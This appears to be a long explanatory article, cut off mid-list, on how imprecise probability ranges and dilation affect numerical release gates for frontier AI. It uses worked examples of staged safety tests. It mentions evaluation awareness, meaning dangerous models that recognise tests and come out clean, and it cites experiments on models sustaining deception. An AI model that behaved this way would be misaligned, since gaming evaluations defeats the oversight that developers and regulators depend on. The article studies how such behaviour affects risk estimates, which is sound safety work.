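# When testing widens an AI risk estimate: dilation and dynamic inconsistency in staged evaluations

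## Release gates and risk estimates given as ranges

A release gate is a rule that allows a developer to release an AI model only if the estimated risk of serious harm meets a limit. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, apply such gates to their own releases, and lawmakers in the European Union and California have begun to build on them. The estimate comes largely from evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. It is often a range, such as 0.5% to 2%, because the evidence does not support a single figure. Theory much older than frontier AI covers how people should revise such ranges and act on them. It matters for gates because a new test result can affect a range in ways that it cannot affect a single number.

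### How a gate works

Release gates take their general form from risk management in other industries. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a loop. A developer first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then gathers evidence, estimates how likely and how severe the possible harms are, and compares the estimate with the level it set. If the risk is acceptable, the developer can release the model. Otherwise, it adds safeguards, such as output filters, and assesses the risk again.

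Each pass through this loop is an evaluation round, a stage of testing after which the developer updates the estimate and applies the gate again. One model can go through many rounds, and some may come before training ends. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should be required to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards). More rounds come before release, and after it, as data on real use and incident reports arrive. The process then starts over with the next model, for which the last model's estimate is usually the obvious starting point.

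Current frameworks mostly describe the limit in words, as capabilities. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies, and all fell below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate, often because their thresholds used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk after safeguards exceeds acceptable levels.

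A numerical limit is therefore tidier than most of what companies have published, but it is realistic. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists a percentage range paired with a range of damages as one acceptable form for a risk estimate. Under the code, developers should also leave a safety margin for what their assessments may have missed.

### Why the estimate is a range

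Little direct evidence exists about catastrophic harm from AI. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, distinguishes randomness from ignorance, which a single probability combines. He gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. Which face comes up is random, but you are also ignorant of what is on the three hidden faces, and no theory of dice can tell you.

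Cyber intrusions are common enough that analysts can collect statistics on them, so much of the uncertainty about them comes from randomness. Lohn argues that uncertainty about AI catastrophes comes mostly from ignorance. He cites an experiment in which models kept up a deceptive behaviour 85% of the time, but analysts can't tell from that figure when a model in ordinary use would start deceiving anyone or how society would respond.

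With so little evidence, experts disagree widely. Lohn reports a study in which a "skeptical" group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.001 and a "concerned" group put it at 0.25, which is 250 times higher. A gate with its limit between these figures would open under the first group's estimate and stay shut under the second's. Part of the gap arose because the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical reasoning with many steps, while the skeptics tended to doubt that such reasoning was useful. A few more tests on a particular model seem unlikely to settle that disagreement.

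People who have looked closely at the same system can also disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR, which had extensive access to non-public data, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models covered was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

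The evidence gives no reason to weight the two groups equally, and different weights change their average by a large factor. This makes it hard to justify putting a single average into the gate, such as the figure of about 0.125 that equal weights give. Lohn makes a similar objection to replacing a point estimate with a full probability distribution, which he thinks imposes a structure that analysts can rarely justify.

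Lohn's own remedy is to report two numbers, Belief and Plausibility. Belief measures how strongly the evidence supports a claim, and Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it. For a star on the half-hidden die, they are 1/6 and 4/6. These are also the lowest and highest probabilities the evidence allows, but Lohn warns that this reading can fail when analysts combine experts who conflict. Suppose one expert assigns a 15% probability to a catastrophe and another assigns 20%, and each assigns the rest to no catastrophe. Dempster's rule, a standard way of combining them, yields 4.2% for both Belief and Plausibility. This is lower than either expert's figure because the rule treats their opinions as two independent pieces of evidence against catastrophe. Anyone who wants bounds on the probability needs a range that keeps both opinions, here 15% to 20%.

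### Sets of probabilities and the worst-case rule

That object is the set of all probability assignments that the evidence leaves open, used in place of a single assignment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee in which each member holds one complete opinion and the committee as a whole represents what you believe. The range for an event runs from the smallest probability that any member of the set gives it (the lower estimate) to the largest (the upper estimate). The half-hidden die might have one, two, three or four stars, so the set has four members, and the range for rolling a star is 1/6 to 4/6.

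A range summarizes a set of probability distributions and leaves out some of the information in it. Suppose an urn holds ninety marbles, of which thirty are red and the other sixty are blue or yellow in some unknown proportion. The probability of blue ranges from 0 to 2/3, and so does the probability of yellow. Those two ranges alone don't show that the two probabilities add up to exactly 2/3 in every distribution in the set. Two different sets can have the same range for an event and still change differently when updated on the same evidence.

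Bayes' rule says that the probability of an event, once you have learned some fact, is the probability of the event and the fact together divided by the probability of the fact. Prior-by-prior updating applies this rule to every member of the set that gave the fact a nonzero probability, and keeps all the results. Suppose someone rolls the die and tells you only that it did not land on either of the two faces you know to be blank. If the die has one star, the new probability of a star is (1/6) ÷ (4/6) = 1/4. If it has four stars, the new probability is (4/6) ÷ (4/6) = 1. The range has gone from 1/6–4/6 to 1/4–1.

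An option's expected value is the sum of its outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. A set of probabilities gives an option one expected value for each member of the set, so a decision-maker also needs a rule for comparing options. The best-known rule, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave in 1989, is to choose the option whose lowest expected value over the set is highest. It is called the worst-case rule, or maxmin.

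A bet that pays 1 if you draw red from the urn is worth 1/3 whatever the mix of blue and yellow, while the same bet on blue is worth anything from 0 to 2/3. The rule compares the worst cases, 1/3 and 0, and picks red. Given a choice between a bet that pays 1 on any marble except a blue one and a bet that pays 1 on any marble except a red one, the rule picks the second, because the first could be worth as little as 1/3 and the second is worth exactly 2/3. Many people make both of these choices in experiments, although some studies find the pattern less common than its reputation suggests. No single probability distribution can produce both choices, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the reverse.

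How cautious the rule is depends entirely on which probabilities are in the set. The rule uses the least favourable probability that the evidence leaves open, which is much milder than assuming the least favourable outcome anyone can imagine. Developers sometimes reason similarly already. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had.

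### A worked example

Suppose a developer has a new model with a 1% probability of being dangerous, meaning that releasing it would lead to serious harm. (For scale, OpenAI's framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.) The developer has one test, which raises a false alarm on 20% of safe models.

It is less clear how often dangerous models test clean, and the evidence allows two readings. On reading A, they test clean 50% of the time. On reading B, they test clean every time, because they recognise that they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. This ability is called evaluation awareness, and developers worry about it. Anthropic cites the possibility of AI systems that can detect and manipulate testing as a reason it cannot make guarantees about its own safeguards. Any mixture of A and B is also possible, so the chance that a dangerous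 model tests clean could be anywhere from 50% to 100%.

The set therefore has one member for each value between 50% and 100%. The probability of danger is 1% in every member, so the lower and upper estimates of danger are both 1% before the test. The members differ only in probabilities that involve the test result. For example, the probability that the model is dangerous and also tests clean ranges from 0.5% to 1%.

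The payoffs, in arbitrary units, are these:

| | Model is safe | Model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 1.2 | −98.8 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 |

If *p* is the probability of danger, the expected value of release is

1.2 × (1 − *p*) − 98.8 × *p* = 1.2 − 100*p*.

Each percentage point added to *p*, the probability of serious harm, lowers the expected payoff from release by one unit. Releasing and holding have the same expected payoff when *p* is 1.2%, so 1.2% is the limit, the highest probability at which release is still acceptable. A limit therefore reflects values as much as risk. Someone who sets it at 1.2% has judged the harm from releasing a dangerous model to be about 82 times as large as the benefit from releasing a safe one.

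When *p* is a range, the value of release, 1.2 − 100*p*, is also a range, and it is lowest at the upper estimate. The worst-case rule compares this lowest value with the 0 from holding, so it favors release when the upper estimate is below 1.2% and holding when it is above, with a tie at 1.2%. A regulator who checks whether the upper estimate is under the 1.2% limit will therefore always reach the same verdict here as an economist who applies the worst-case rule. With a range of 0.5% to 2%, release is worth between −0.8 and 0.7, so both would hold.

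The lower estimate does not affect the decision, so the rule treats a model whose risk might be anywhere from 0% to 2% the same as one whose risk is known to be 2%. Some developers will find this harsh. The rule is still far more permissive than one based only on outcomes, which would never allow release because release can always end in −98.8.

The match between the two tests also depends on holding being worth 0 no matter what. The example leaves out rival developers, who could change that value. The first version of Anthropic's policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one developer pauses while others continue with weaker protections. If that is right, holding has an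 uncertain value of its own, and a fixed limit on the upper estimate may no longer agree with the worst-case rule.

Before any test, the upper estimate is 1%, which is under the limit. Release is worth 1.2 − 100 × 0.01 = 0.2, which is more than 0, so the gate opens.

A careful developer would probably want to run the test anyway, but this can lead to two problems. The first is that the result may widen the range. The estimate of danger can go from exactly 1% to an interval that extends both below and above 1%, whether the model passes or fails. Statisticians call this dilation. It can't happen with a single probability, because the estimates that could follow a test must average out to the estimate before it, so if one result raises the figure, another must lower it.

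The other problem is that the gate may force the developer to reverse its plan. Before the test, the developer can judge that the best plan is to release the model whatever the result. After the test, the gate can block release under the same payoffs and the same rule, and it would have done so after the other result as well.

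## How a test can widen the range whatever it finds

A test dilates an event if, after every result the test could give, the new range for the event strictly contains the old one. The statistician I. J. Good discussed a case in print in 1974, but the first systematic study came from Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993), in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*. Write L(E) and U(E) for the lower and upper estimates of an event E, and L(E | r) and U(E | r) for the estimates after a result r, with prior-by-prior updating. Dilation means that

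L(E | r) < L(E) ≤ U(E) < U(E | r) for every possible result r.

The old range can be a single number, in which case L(E) and U(E) are equal. Under a looser definition that is also in use, one end can stay where it was as long as the other moves outwards.

### Two tosses of a coin

In the standard example, someone tosses a coin twice. Each toss lands heads with probability 1/2, but the second toss may depend on the first in an unknown way. Let *q* be the probability that both tosses land heads. *q* could be anything from 0 to 1/2, so the set has a member for each value in that range.

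Before the first toss, the probability of heads on the second is exactly 1/2 in every member. If the first toss lands heads, that probability becomes *q* ÷ 1/2 = 2*q*. If it lands tails, the probability becomes (1/2 − *q*) ÷ 1/2 = 1 − 2*q*. Across the members, both expressions take every value from 0 to 1, so the estimate widens from exactly 1/2 to that whole range whichever way the first toss lands.

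Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, describe the two ends of the new range as opposing hypotheses about how the second toss works. At *q* = 1/2 the second toss always matches the first, and at *q* = 0 it is always the opposite. Anyone who sees heads on the first toss and can't choose between these hypotheses has to keep both 1 and 0 as possible probabilities of heads on the second.

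Seidenfeld and Wasserman also give a medical version of the example. A doctor tells you that you have a fatal disease with probability 1/2 and that there will be a blood test tomorrow. Whatever the test shows, the doctor's probability that you have the disease will then range from 0 to 1. Seidenfeld and Wasserman ask whether you should agree to the test, and whether it would make sense to pay the doctor not to do it. The probabilities are the same as in the coin example, with the blood test in place of the first toss and the disease in place of the second. The story sounds absurd because doctors normally know which result is the bad one before they order a test, and this doctor doesn't.

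*Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) gives a less contrived case. Two patients enter a clinical trial, and a fair draw gives one of them treatment I and the other treatment II. By symmetry, the probability that the first patient improves more than the second is 1/2. Once the draw is known, that probability depends on which treatment works better, and if nobody has any idea about that, it could be anything from 0 to 1. Most people would find this unremarkable, because the 1/2 came from the fairness of the draw, which no longer matters once the result is known.

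### Why both ends move outwards

If a test with two results, heads and tails, is relevant to an event, then on any single probability assignment one result raises the event's probability and the other lowers it. Which result raises it can vary across a set of assignments, so heads may be evidence for the event on some and against it on others. Heads then raises the probability on the first group and lowers it on the second, and tails does the reverse. Either result can therefore widen the range at both ends.

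In a discussion published with Wasserman and Seidenfeld's *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (1994), the statistician Constantinos Goutis suggested that the extra uncertainty existed before the test. The probability of the event was exact, but the probability of the event together with each test result was not, and someone looking only at the first probability would not notice. In the coin case, the hidden quantity is *q*.

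Two theorems in the 1993 paper establish how much disagreement is needed for dilation. Both use the concept of independence. An event and a test result are independent under a given probability assignment if learning the result does not change the event's probability.

Theorem 2.1 gives a necessary condition for dilation in sets that include every mixture of their members. If a test dilates an event, then for each result the set must contain a member on which the event and that result are independent. This follows from continuity. After the result, the event's probability has fallen on the member at the new lower estimate, so the event and the result are negatively correlated on that member. The event's probability has risen on the member at the new upper estimate, so on that member they are positively correlated. As the weight in a mixture of the two members shifts gradually from the first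 to the second, the correlation goes from negative to positive, so at some mixture it is zero, and that mixture belongs to the set. For the coin, it is *q* = 1/4, where the two tosses are independent.

This rules out dilation in many cases. If a result raises the event's probability under every member of the set, or lowers it under every member, then no member makes the result irrelevant and the test can't dilate the event. Pedersen and Wheeler stress that if every member makes the test irrelevant, the test doesn't change the event's probability under any of them. They argue that some of the most sensational examples in the philosophical literature mistakenly describe two events as independent and then allow them to interact.

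Theorem 2.3 gives a sufficient condition. A test dilates an event if each possible result counts against the event under some member that gave it the lowest probability and in favour of it under some member that gave it the highest. Whatever the result, a member at the bottom of the old range then moves down and one at the top moves up. When the old range is a single number, every member is at both the bottom and the top, so two members that differ on which result counts against the event are enough.

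Some cases meet the first condition but not the second, and in these the test may or may not dilate the event. Pedersen and Wheeler proposed a condition meant to decide all such cases. It requires that, for each result, the members near the new lower estimate have fallen and those near the new upper estimate have risen. Nielsen and Stewart (2021), in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, showed that this condition is not enough. In their example, one member gives an event a probability of 25% and another gives it 62.5%. After one result, these become 5.6% and 92.3%. After the other, the 25% rises to 83.3% and the 62.5% falls to 27.3%. The members differ sharply on what each result means, and one of their mixtures makes the test irrelevant. But the test doesn't dilate the event, because the range after the second result, 27.3% to 83.3%, leaves out the bottom of the original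 range.

The example shows what dilation requires when the old range has some width. One result moves the high and low members apart, which widens the range. The other moves them towards each other, so they must cross far enough that the high member ends up below where the low one started, and the low member above where the high one started. In the example, the high member had to fall from 62.5% to below 25% and stopped just short. Wasserman and Seidenfeld worked out the exact condition for two members whose dependence on the test is equally strong and opposite in direction. Dilation occurs when the uncertainty about the dependence is large enough compared with the uncertainty about the event.

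### The ranges in the worked example

The frontier model from the worked example has a 1% probability of being dangerous in every member of the set. The old range therefore has no width, and any disagreement about direction is enough to widen it. Out of 100,000 such models, on average 1,000 are dangerous and 99,000 are safe. The test clears 80% of the safe ones (79,200) and flags the other 19,800.

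On reading A, the test flags 500 of the dangerous models and clears the other 500. The probability that a model is dangerous is then 500 ÷ 79,700, or 0.63%, after a clean result and 500 ÷ 20,300, or 2.46%, after a flag. On reading B, all 1,000 dangerous models recognise the test and come out clean. The probability is then 1,000 ÷ 80,200, or 1.25%, after a clean result and zero after a flag, because only safe models are flagged.

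| Chance that a dangerous model tests clean | Before the test | After a clean result | After a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (reading A) | 1% | 0.63% | 2.46% |
| 80% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 100% (reading B) | 1% | 1.25% | 0% |

The estimated probability of danger is exactly 1% before the test. It widens to 0.63%–1.25% after a clean result and to 0%–2.46% after a flag. Both ranges contain 1%, so the test dilates the estimate whatever it finds. The upper end is above the 1.2% limit in both cases.

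On reading B, a clean result is slightly bad news, because a dangerous model always tests clean and a safe one does so only 80% of the time. In the middle row, dangerous models also test clean 80% of the time, so the result gives no information about whether a model is dangerous. This row is the independent member that Theorem 2.1 requires. A clean result is reassuring if dangerous models test clean less than 80% of the time, and a flag is reassuring if they test clean more often than that.

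A flag widens the range about four times as much as a clean result does. For any one member, a result moves the estimate by the covariance of danger and that result (the probability of both together, minus the product of their separate probabilities) divided by the probability of the result. On reading A, the covariance of danger and a clean result is 0.5% − 1% × 79.7%, or about −0.3 percentage points, and the covariance of danger and a flag is the same size with the opposite sign. Dividing by 79.7% gives a fall of 0.37 points after a clean result, while dividing by 20.3% gives a rise of 1.46 points after a flag. Dilation is therefore largest after rare results, and in safety testing the rare result is usually the flag.

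### Ordinary widening

A range can also widen without any dilation. Suppose that, for the same test, the evidence has settled on reading A, and the uncertainty is about how common danger is before testing, from 0.5% to 1.5%. A clean result narrows the range to 0.31%–0.94%. A flag raises both ends, to 1.24%–3.67%, and makes the range more than twice as wide as it was before the test.

All the members here have the same likelihoods for each result. Dangerous models trigger a flag 50% of the time and safe ones 20%, so a flag multiplies the odds of danger by 2.5 on every member, and a clean result multiplies them by 0.625. The upper estimate stays roughly three times the lower one throughout. A flag widens the range because it raises both estimates, and the same ratio between higher estimates is a larger gap in percentage points. A developer who sees the range widen in this way has learned that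 the model is more likely to be dangerous than it seemed.

Caprio and Seidenfeld (2023), in *Constriction for sets of probabilities*, studied the reverse of dilation, in which the new range lies inside the old one whatever the test finds. They proved that prior-by-prior updating can't produce this with a test that has finitely many results. If one result lowers the probability given by the prior behind the old upper estimate, some other result must raise it, so the upper estimate can't fall in every case. Likewise, the lower estimate can't rise in every case. The exceptions need infinitely many results and a range that excludes its own endpoints, which a safety team won't encounter. An accurate test can still narrow the range after every result by moving it up or down. If the starting range is 40% to 60% and the test is right 99% of the time for both safe and dangerous models, one result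 gives 98.5% to 99.3% and the other gives 0.7% to 1.5%.

Dilation doesn't require an exact starting figure either. If the probability of danger could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%, and for each value in that range dangerous models could test clean at any rate from 50% to 100%, then a clean result gives a range of 0.31%–1.87% and a flag gives 0%–3.67%. Both contain the old range, as Theorem 2.3 implies, because at either end of the old range each result could be evidence for or against danger.

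### Distention

Dilation concerns one event, but in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, Stewart and Nielsen asked whether a test can also spread out the whole set. They measure the distance between two members by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two members give to the same event. The size of a set is the largest distance between any two members, and a test distends the set if this size grows after every possible result.

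A test can do either of these things without the other. Suppose one member gives a claim a probability of 10%, another gives it 90%, and someone tosses a fair coin unrelated to the claim. The coin and the claim "match" if the coin lands heads and the claim is true, or if it lands tails and the claim is false. Both members give a match a probability of 50%. After heads, a match just means that the claim is true, so their probabilities for a match become 10% and 90%. After tails, they become 90% and 10%. The toss has dilated the match, but the largest disagreement between the members is 80 points both before and after it, because the toss connected the match to a claim they already disagreed about. Stewart and Nielsen also construct a set whose size grows from 0.10 to 0.17 after one result and to 0.11 after the other, although no test dilates any event in it.

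The test in the worked example causes both dilation and distention. Before the test, the largest difference between readings A and B is 0.5 percentage points, on the probability that the model is dangerous and tests clean. Afterwards, their probabilities of danger differ by 0.62 points if the result is clean and 2.46 points if it is a flag. Dilation is the concern for a gate based on a single hazard. Distention matters more to a group that needs to agree on many questions at once, and Stewart and Nielsen point out that a devious experimenter could use it to keep such a group from reaching agreement, at least for a while.

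### Whether more data removes it

A range that dilates after one round of testing may still narrow with more evidence. A theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins says, roughly, that people who start with different probabilities but agree about what is possible will almost surely come to agree as they share more evidence. Others have extended it to some sets of probabilities, and Stewart and Nielsen note that dilation is compatible with agreement in the long run. They also quote a warning from Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman that the limit can be a poor guide to the short run. The three found that dilation occurs even in the limit in certain models used in robust Bayesian statistics, where analysts work with many starting probabilities at once.

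The worked example doesn't meet the theorem's condition, because readings A and B differ on what is possible. The test flags half of dangerous models on A but never flags one on B.

Suppose the developer runs the test ten times on the same model. Assume that a dangerous model tests clean at some fixed rate between 50% and 100%, and that the runs are otherwise independent. If all ten runs come back clean, the estimate of danger ranges from 0.009% to 8.6%, with an upper end almost seven times as high as after one clean run. If eight are clean and two are flags, as a safe model would average, the range is 0% to 1%, and the upper end is the same as before testing. Repeating the test can never bring the upper end below 1%, because the set still includes an estimate based on dangerous models testing clean 80% of the time, the same rate as safe models, and at that rate the results can't distinguish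 the two.

Repeating the test does help under the stronger assumption that every dangerous model behaves on all its runs either exactly as in reading A or exactly as in reading B, and that only the proportions are unknown. One flag then shows that the model is not of the type that always recognises the test, and eight clean results and two flags give a range of 0% to 0.15%. Whether repetition helps therefore depends on whether an individual model can have a rate such as 80%, and ten runs of the same test can't settle that for a model that might be safe anyway.

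More detailed starting knowledge can also reduce dilation. Wasserman and Seidenfeld consider an unknown success rate and divide the range from 0 to 1 into *k* equal intervals. Analysts give each interval a probability of 1/*k*, leave open how that probability is spread within it, and then observe one trial. Only intervals near the middle of the scale dilate, and the share of the scale they cover shrinks in proportion to 1/*k*.

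### A check to run before testing

A developer can work out whether a test will dilate an estimate before running it, because the definition covers every possible result. The developer lists the members of the set, with each member's probability of danger and its probability of each test result for safe and for dangerous models. The range alone is not enough, because dilation depends on how danger and the test are connected. The developer then applies Bayes' rule to every member for each possible result, and compares the smallest and largest figures for that result with the old range. The test dilates the estimate exactly when every new range extends past the old one at both ends.

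Mixtures need no separate calculation, because Stewart and Nielsen prove that updating a mixture of members gives a mixture of the updated members. The highest and lowest figures therefore come from the members on the list. The worked example applies Bayes' rule four times, for readings A and B after a clean result and after a flag.

It is often enough to ask a quicker question, which is whether dangerous models could test clean more often than safe ones and whether they could also do so less often. If the evidence rules out one of these, the members agree on whether a clean result raises or lowers the probability of danger, and the test can't dilate the estimate. If both are possible, the developer has to calculate the range after each result, because the test may still not dilate the estimate. Suppose the set comes from two experts. One puts the probability of danger at 0.5% and accepts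 reading A, and the other puts it at 1.5% and accepts reading B. A clean result changes their estimates to 0.31% and 1.87%, which widens the range at both ends. A flag changes them to 1.24% and 0%. That range excludes the old upper estimate of 1.5%, so this test does not dilate their joint estimate, even though they take opposite views of what each result shows.

The list has to be complete for the test the developer plans. With a single run, checking clean rates of 50% and 100% is enough, because a rate of 80% is equivalent to a mixture of the two. With ten runs, those two rates are not enough, because a model that tests clean 80% of the time on every run behaves differently from a population in which some models test clean half the time and others always do. If eight runs were clean and two were flagged, a developer who checked only 50% and 100% would report an upper estimate of 0.15%,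 whereas including every rate between them gives 1%.

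## Writing down the set before testing

For that check, the developer has to list the set's members before the test produces a result. The developer may be tempted to record only the range for danger, since the gate uses nothing else.

### What a range for danger leaves out

Without reading B, dangerous models in the worked example test clean exactly 50% of the time. The estimated probability of danger before the test is exactly 1% with or without B. Without B, a clean result lowers the estimate to 0.63% and opens the gate, and a flag raises it to 2.46% and shuts the gate, which is what a developer wants from a safety test. With B included, the gate shuts after either result.

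Other sets lie between these two. They share the 1% and the lowest clean rate of 50%, and differ in the highest clean rate they allow for dangerous models:

| Highest clean rate for dangerous models | After a clean result | After a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (reading A only) | 0.63% | 2.46% |
| 80% | 0.63%–1% | 1%–2.46% |
| 90% | 0.63%–1.12% | 0.50%–2.46% |
| 100% (reading B included) | 0.63%–1.25% | 0%–2.46% |

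If *c* is that highest rate, the upper estimate after a clean result is 0.01*c* ÷ (0.01*c* + 0.792). It exceeds 1%, and dilation begins, when *c* exceeds 80%. It exceeds the 1.2% limit when *c* exceeds about 96%. Release after a clean result therefore depends on whether a dangerous model could get past the test more than about 96% of the time, and a record of the range for danger doesn't include that rate.

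Recording the probability of danger and the probability of a clean test separately doesn't help much, because together they only set bounds on the probability of both. As Pedersen and Wheeler set out, that probability can't be larger than the smaller of the two, and it can't be less than zero or less than their sum minus 1. Suppose the file contains only "1% of such models are dangerous" and "80% of such models test clean". The share of models that are dangerous and also test clean could then be anything from 0% to 1%. Someone who keeps every possibility gets a range for danger of 0%–1.25% after a clean result and 0%–5% after a flag, and never releases. Someone who treats the two events as unrelated gets 1% after either result, and always releases. The release decision therefore depends on how the person doing the calculation handles the missing information.

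How the figures are paired also matters. The two experts' set above did not dilate, but the set with every combination of their figures did. So it is safer to ask each expert for a complete row (danger, clean rate if safe, clean rate if dangerous), then ask whether one expert's danger figure could go with another's clean rate.

### Sets built around a best guess

Statisticians often define the set by starting from one probability assignment, the best guess, and including every assignment close to it, rather than by listing members. In the worked example, an assignment gives a probability to each of four outcomes: dangerous and clean, dangerous and flagged, safe and clean, and safe and flagged. Three ways of defining "close" are common.

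- An epsilon-contamination set mixes the best guess, with weight 1 − ε, with any assignment whatsoever, with weight ε. It suits someone who thinks there is a small chance that the best guess is wrong in some unknown way.
- A total-variation neighbourhood admits every assignment that differs from the best guess by at most δ on every event.
- A density-ratio neighbourhood multiplies the best guess's probability for each outcome by a weight and rescales the results to add up to 1. The weights can be anything as long as the largest is at most *k* times the smallest.

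Seidenfeld and Wasserman worked out in their Lemma 3.1 when a contamination set dilates. Pelessoni and Vicig (2021), in *Dilation properties of coherent Nearly-Linear models*, give the condition in a convenient form. Provided the best guess gives all four outcomes some probability, the test dilates danger exactly when, for each result *r*,

−ε × P(safe) × P(not *r*) < cov(danger, *r*) < ε × P(dangerous) × P(not *r*),

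where every probability and the covariance come from the best guess. Dilation therefore needs a best guess on which the test is weak, compared with the doubt ε. If the best guess is reading A, ε has to be more than 37% before the test dilates anything. If dangerous models test clean 75% of the time on the best guess, about 6% is enough. At 80%, where the test is worthless, the covariance is zero and any ε above zero will do.

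Pelessoni and Vicig extend this to a wider family, the nearly-linear models, in which the lower and upper estimates are straight-line functions of the best guess's probability, cut off at 0 and 1. Contamination sets and total-variation neighbourhoods both belong to this family. Pelessoni and Vicig's condition for a test with two results is easy to check: away from the cut-offs, the test dilates an event if the best guess's updated probability for that event stays inside the old range whichever result occurs.

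In the next table, the best guess for dangerous models is 80%, and each set is sized so that the upper estimate is about 1.1%, under the limit.

| Set | Before the test | After a clean result | After a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination, ε = 0.1% | 0.999%–1.099% | 0.999%–1.124% | 0.995%–1.493% |
| Total variation, δ = 0.1 points | 0.900%–1.100% | 0.875%–1.125% | 0.500%–1.500% |
| Density ratio, *k* = 1.1 | 0.910%–1.099% | 0.910%–1.099% | 0.910%–1.099% |

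The contamination set and the total-variation neighbourhood dilate after either result, though the contamination set's lower end falls only slightly after a clean one, from 0.9990% to 0.9988%. After a flag, both sets close the gate, even though the test is uninformative under the best guess. The density-ratio neighbourhood doesn't change.

Contamination has another drawback for a release gate. Pelessoni and Vicig prove that, outside extreme cases, the range from a contamination set widens after every possible result, even where there is no dilation. Around reading A with ε = 0.1%, the range is 0.1 percentage points wide before the test, 0.13 after a clean result and 0.49 after a flag. The range moves each time, as it should, but a developer who picks this form accepts in advance that no result will narrow it.

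The other drawback is that ε has to cover both doubt about the 1% and doubt about the test. That same set allows dangerous models a clean rate of only 45% to 55%. Allowing a rate of 80% would require an ε of about 1.5%, which would raise the upper estimate of danger before the test to 2.5%. A single ε therefore can't represent the developer in the worked example, who is fairly sure of the 1% but unsure of the test.

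Recording the results more coarsely does not reliably prevent dilation. Pelessoni and Vicig show, under fairly mild conditions for the main part of their family of models, that when a test with three or more results dilates an event, some way of merging the results into fewer groups also dilates it. If the best guess treats the event and the results as unrelated, every way of merging the results dilates the event, at least in the looser sense, so turning a detailed score into pass or fail won't help. They add that little is known in general about how to avoid dilation.

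### A form that never dilates

The range from the density-ratio neighbourhood did not change in the table because of how the neighbourhood is defined. An event's odds are highest when every outcome in which it happens gets weight *k* and every other outcome gets weight 1, so the upper odds are *k* times the best guess's odds. By the same reasoning, the lower odds are the best guess's odds divided by *k*. Both relations still hold after any result, with the best guess's updated odds in place of the old ones. A result can therefore raise both ends of the range, lower both or leave both unchanged, but it can't lower one and raise the other, as dilation requires. This holds for any best guess and any *k*.

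Seidenfeld and Wasserman's Theorem 4.1 gives the converse when the best guess is uniform, with all of finitely many outcomes equally likely. Among neighbourhoods that treat the outcomes alike, only the density-ratio kind never dilates. This holds for sets of any size. For example, suppose the best guess treats danger and the test result as two independent fair coins, so that there are four equally likely outcomes. A contamination set with ε = 0.1% is then enough to dilate danger, while a density-ratio neighbourhood with *k* = 100 doesn't dilate it, even though its range for danger runs from about 1% to 99%.

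The theorem covers only a uniform best guess, which nobody has about a frontier model, so its results may not all apply to gates. By the argument about odds, density-ratio neighbourhoods remain immune to dilation around a best guess of 1%. The negative result about other forms carries over only in part. For example, a contamination set of any plausible size around reading A does not dilate on this test, so the developer has to check each planned test separately.

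Seidenfeld and Wasserman's Theorem 2.4 implies that a theory of imprecise probability that allows independent coin flips and forbids dilation reduces to precise probabilities. A small construction shows why. Suppose the probability that a model is dangerous ranges from 0.5% to 1.5%, so the probability that it is safe ranges from 98.5% to 99.5%. We choose 129 of the 256 possible sequences of eight coin tosses, then toss a fair coin eight times. The probability that the model is safe and one of the chosen sequences comes up ranges from 49.6% to 50.1%. We then toss the coin a ninth time and call the result a match if it lands heads and this combined event has happened, or if it lands tails and the event hasn't.

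Before the ninth toss, a match has a probability of exactly 50% in every member. After heads it ranges from 49.6% to 50.1%, and after tails from 49.9% to 50.4%, so the toss dilates it either way. The same can be done to any event whose range has some width, given enough fair coins, so the only way to rule out dilation everywhere is to have no ranges. Density-ratio neighbourhoods are an exception because they contain no coin that is exactly fair in every member. With *k* = 1.1, any event with a best-guess probability of 50%, including a coin landing heads, has a range of 47.6% to 52.4%.

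The match is a contrived event, and no gate depends on it. What the theorem takes away is the hope of a blanket guarantee.

### When a result is unrelated to the danger

An evaluator can also rule out dilation by knowing that a test's results are unrelated to the danger. People easily get this wrong, and Pedersen and Wheeler complain of sensational examples in the literature where writers call events independent and then let them interact.

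In their main case, someone tosses a fair coin and a second coin of unknown bias, and truthfully announces only whether the two match. If they match, prior-by-prior updating widens the fair coin's probability of heads from 1/2 to almost the whole range from 0 to 1, though it seems that learning of the match should leave it at 1/2. The philosopher Roger White took this as a decisive counterexample to imprecise probabilities. Pedersen and Wheeler reply that although the two tosses are independent, the first toss and the announcement generally are not. If the second coin lands heads with probability β, then after a match is announced, the first coin shows heads with probability β as well. The announcement is unrelated to the first toss only if β is 1/2, and the example assumes we know nothing about β.

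The mistake is easy to make because independence splits into several ideas once there is a set of probabilities. Pedersen and Wheeler use three:

- Complete stochastic independence means that in every member, the probability of both events together is the product of their separate probabilities.
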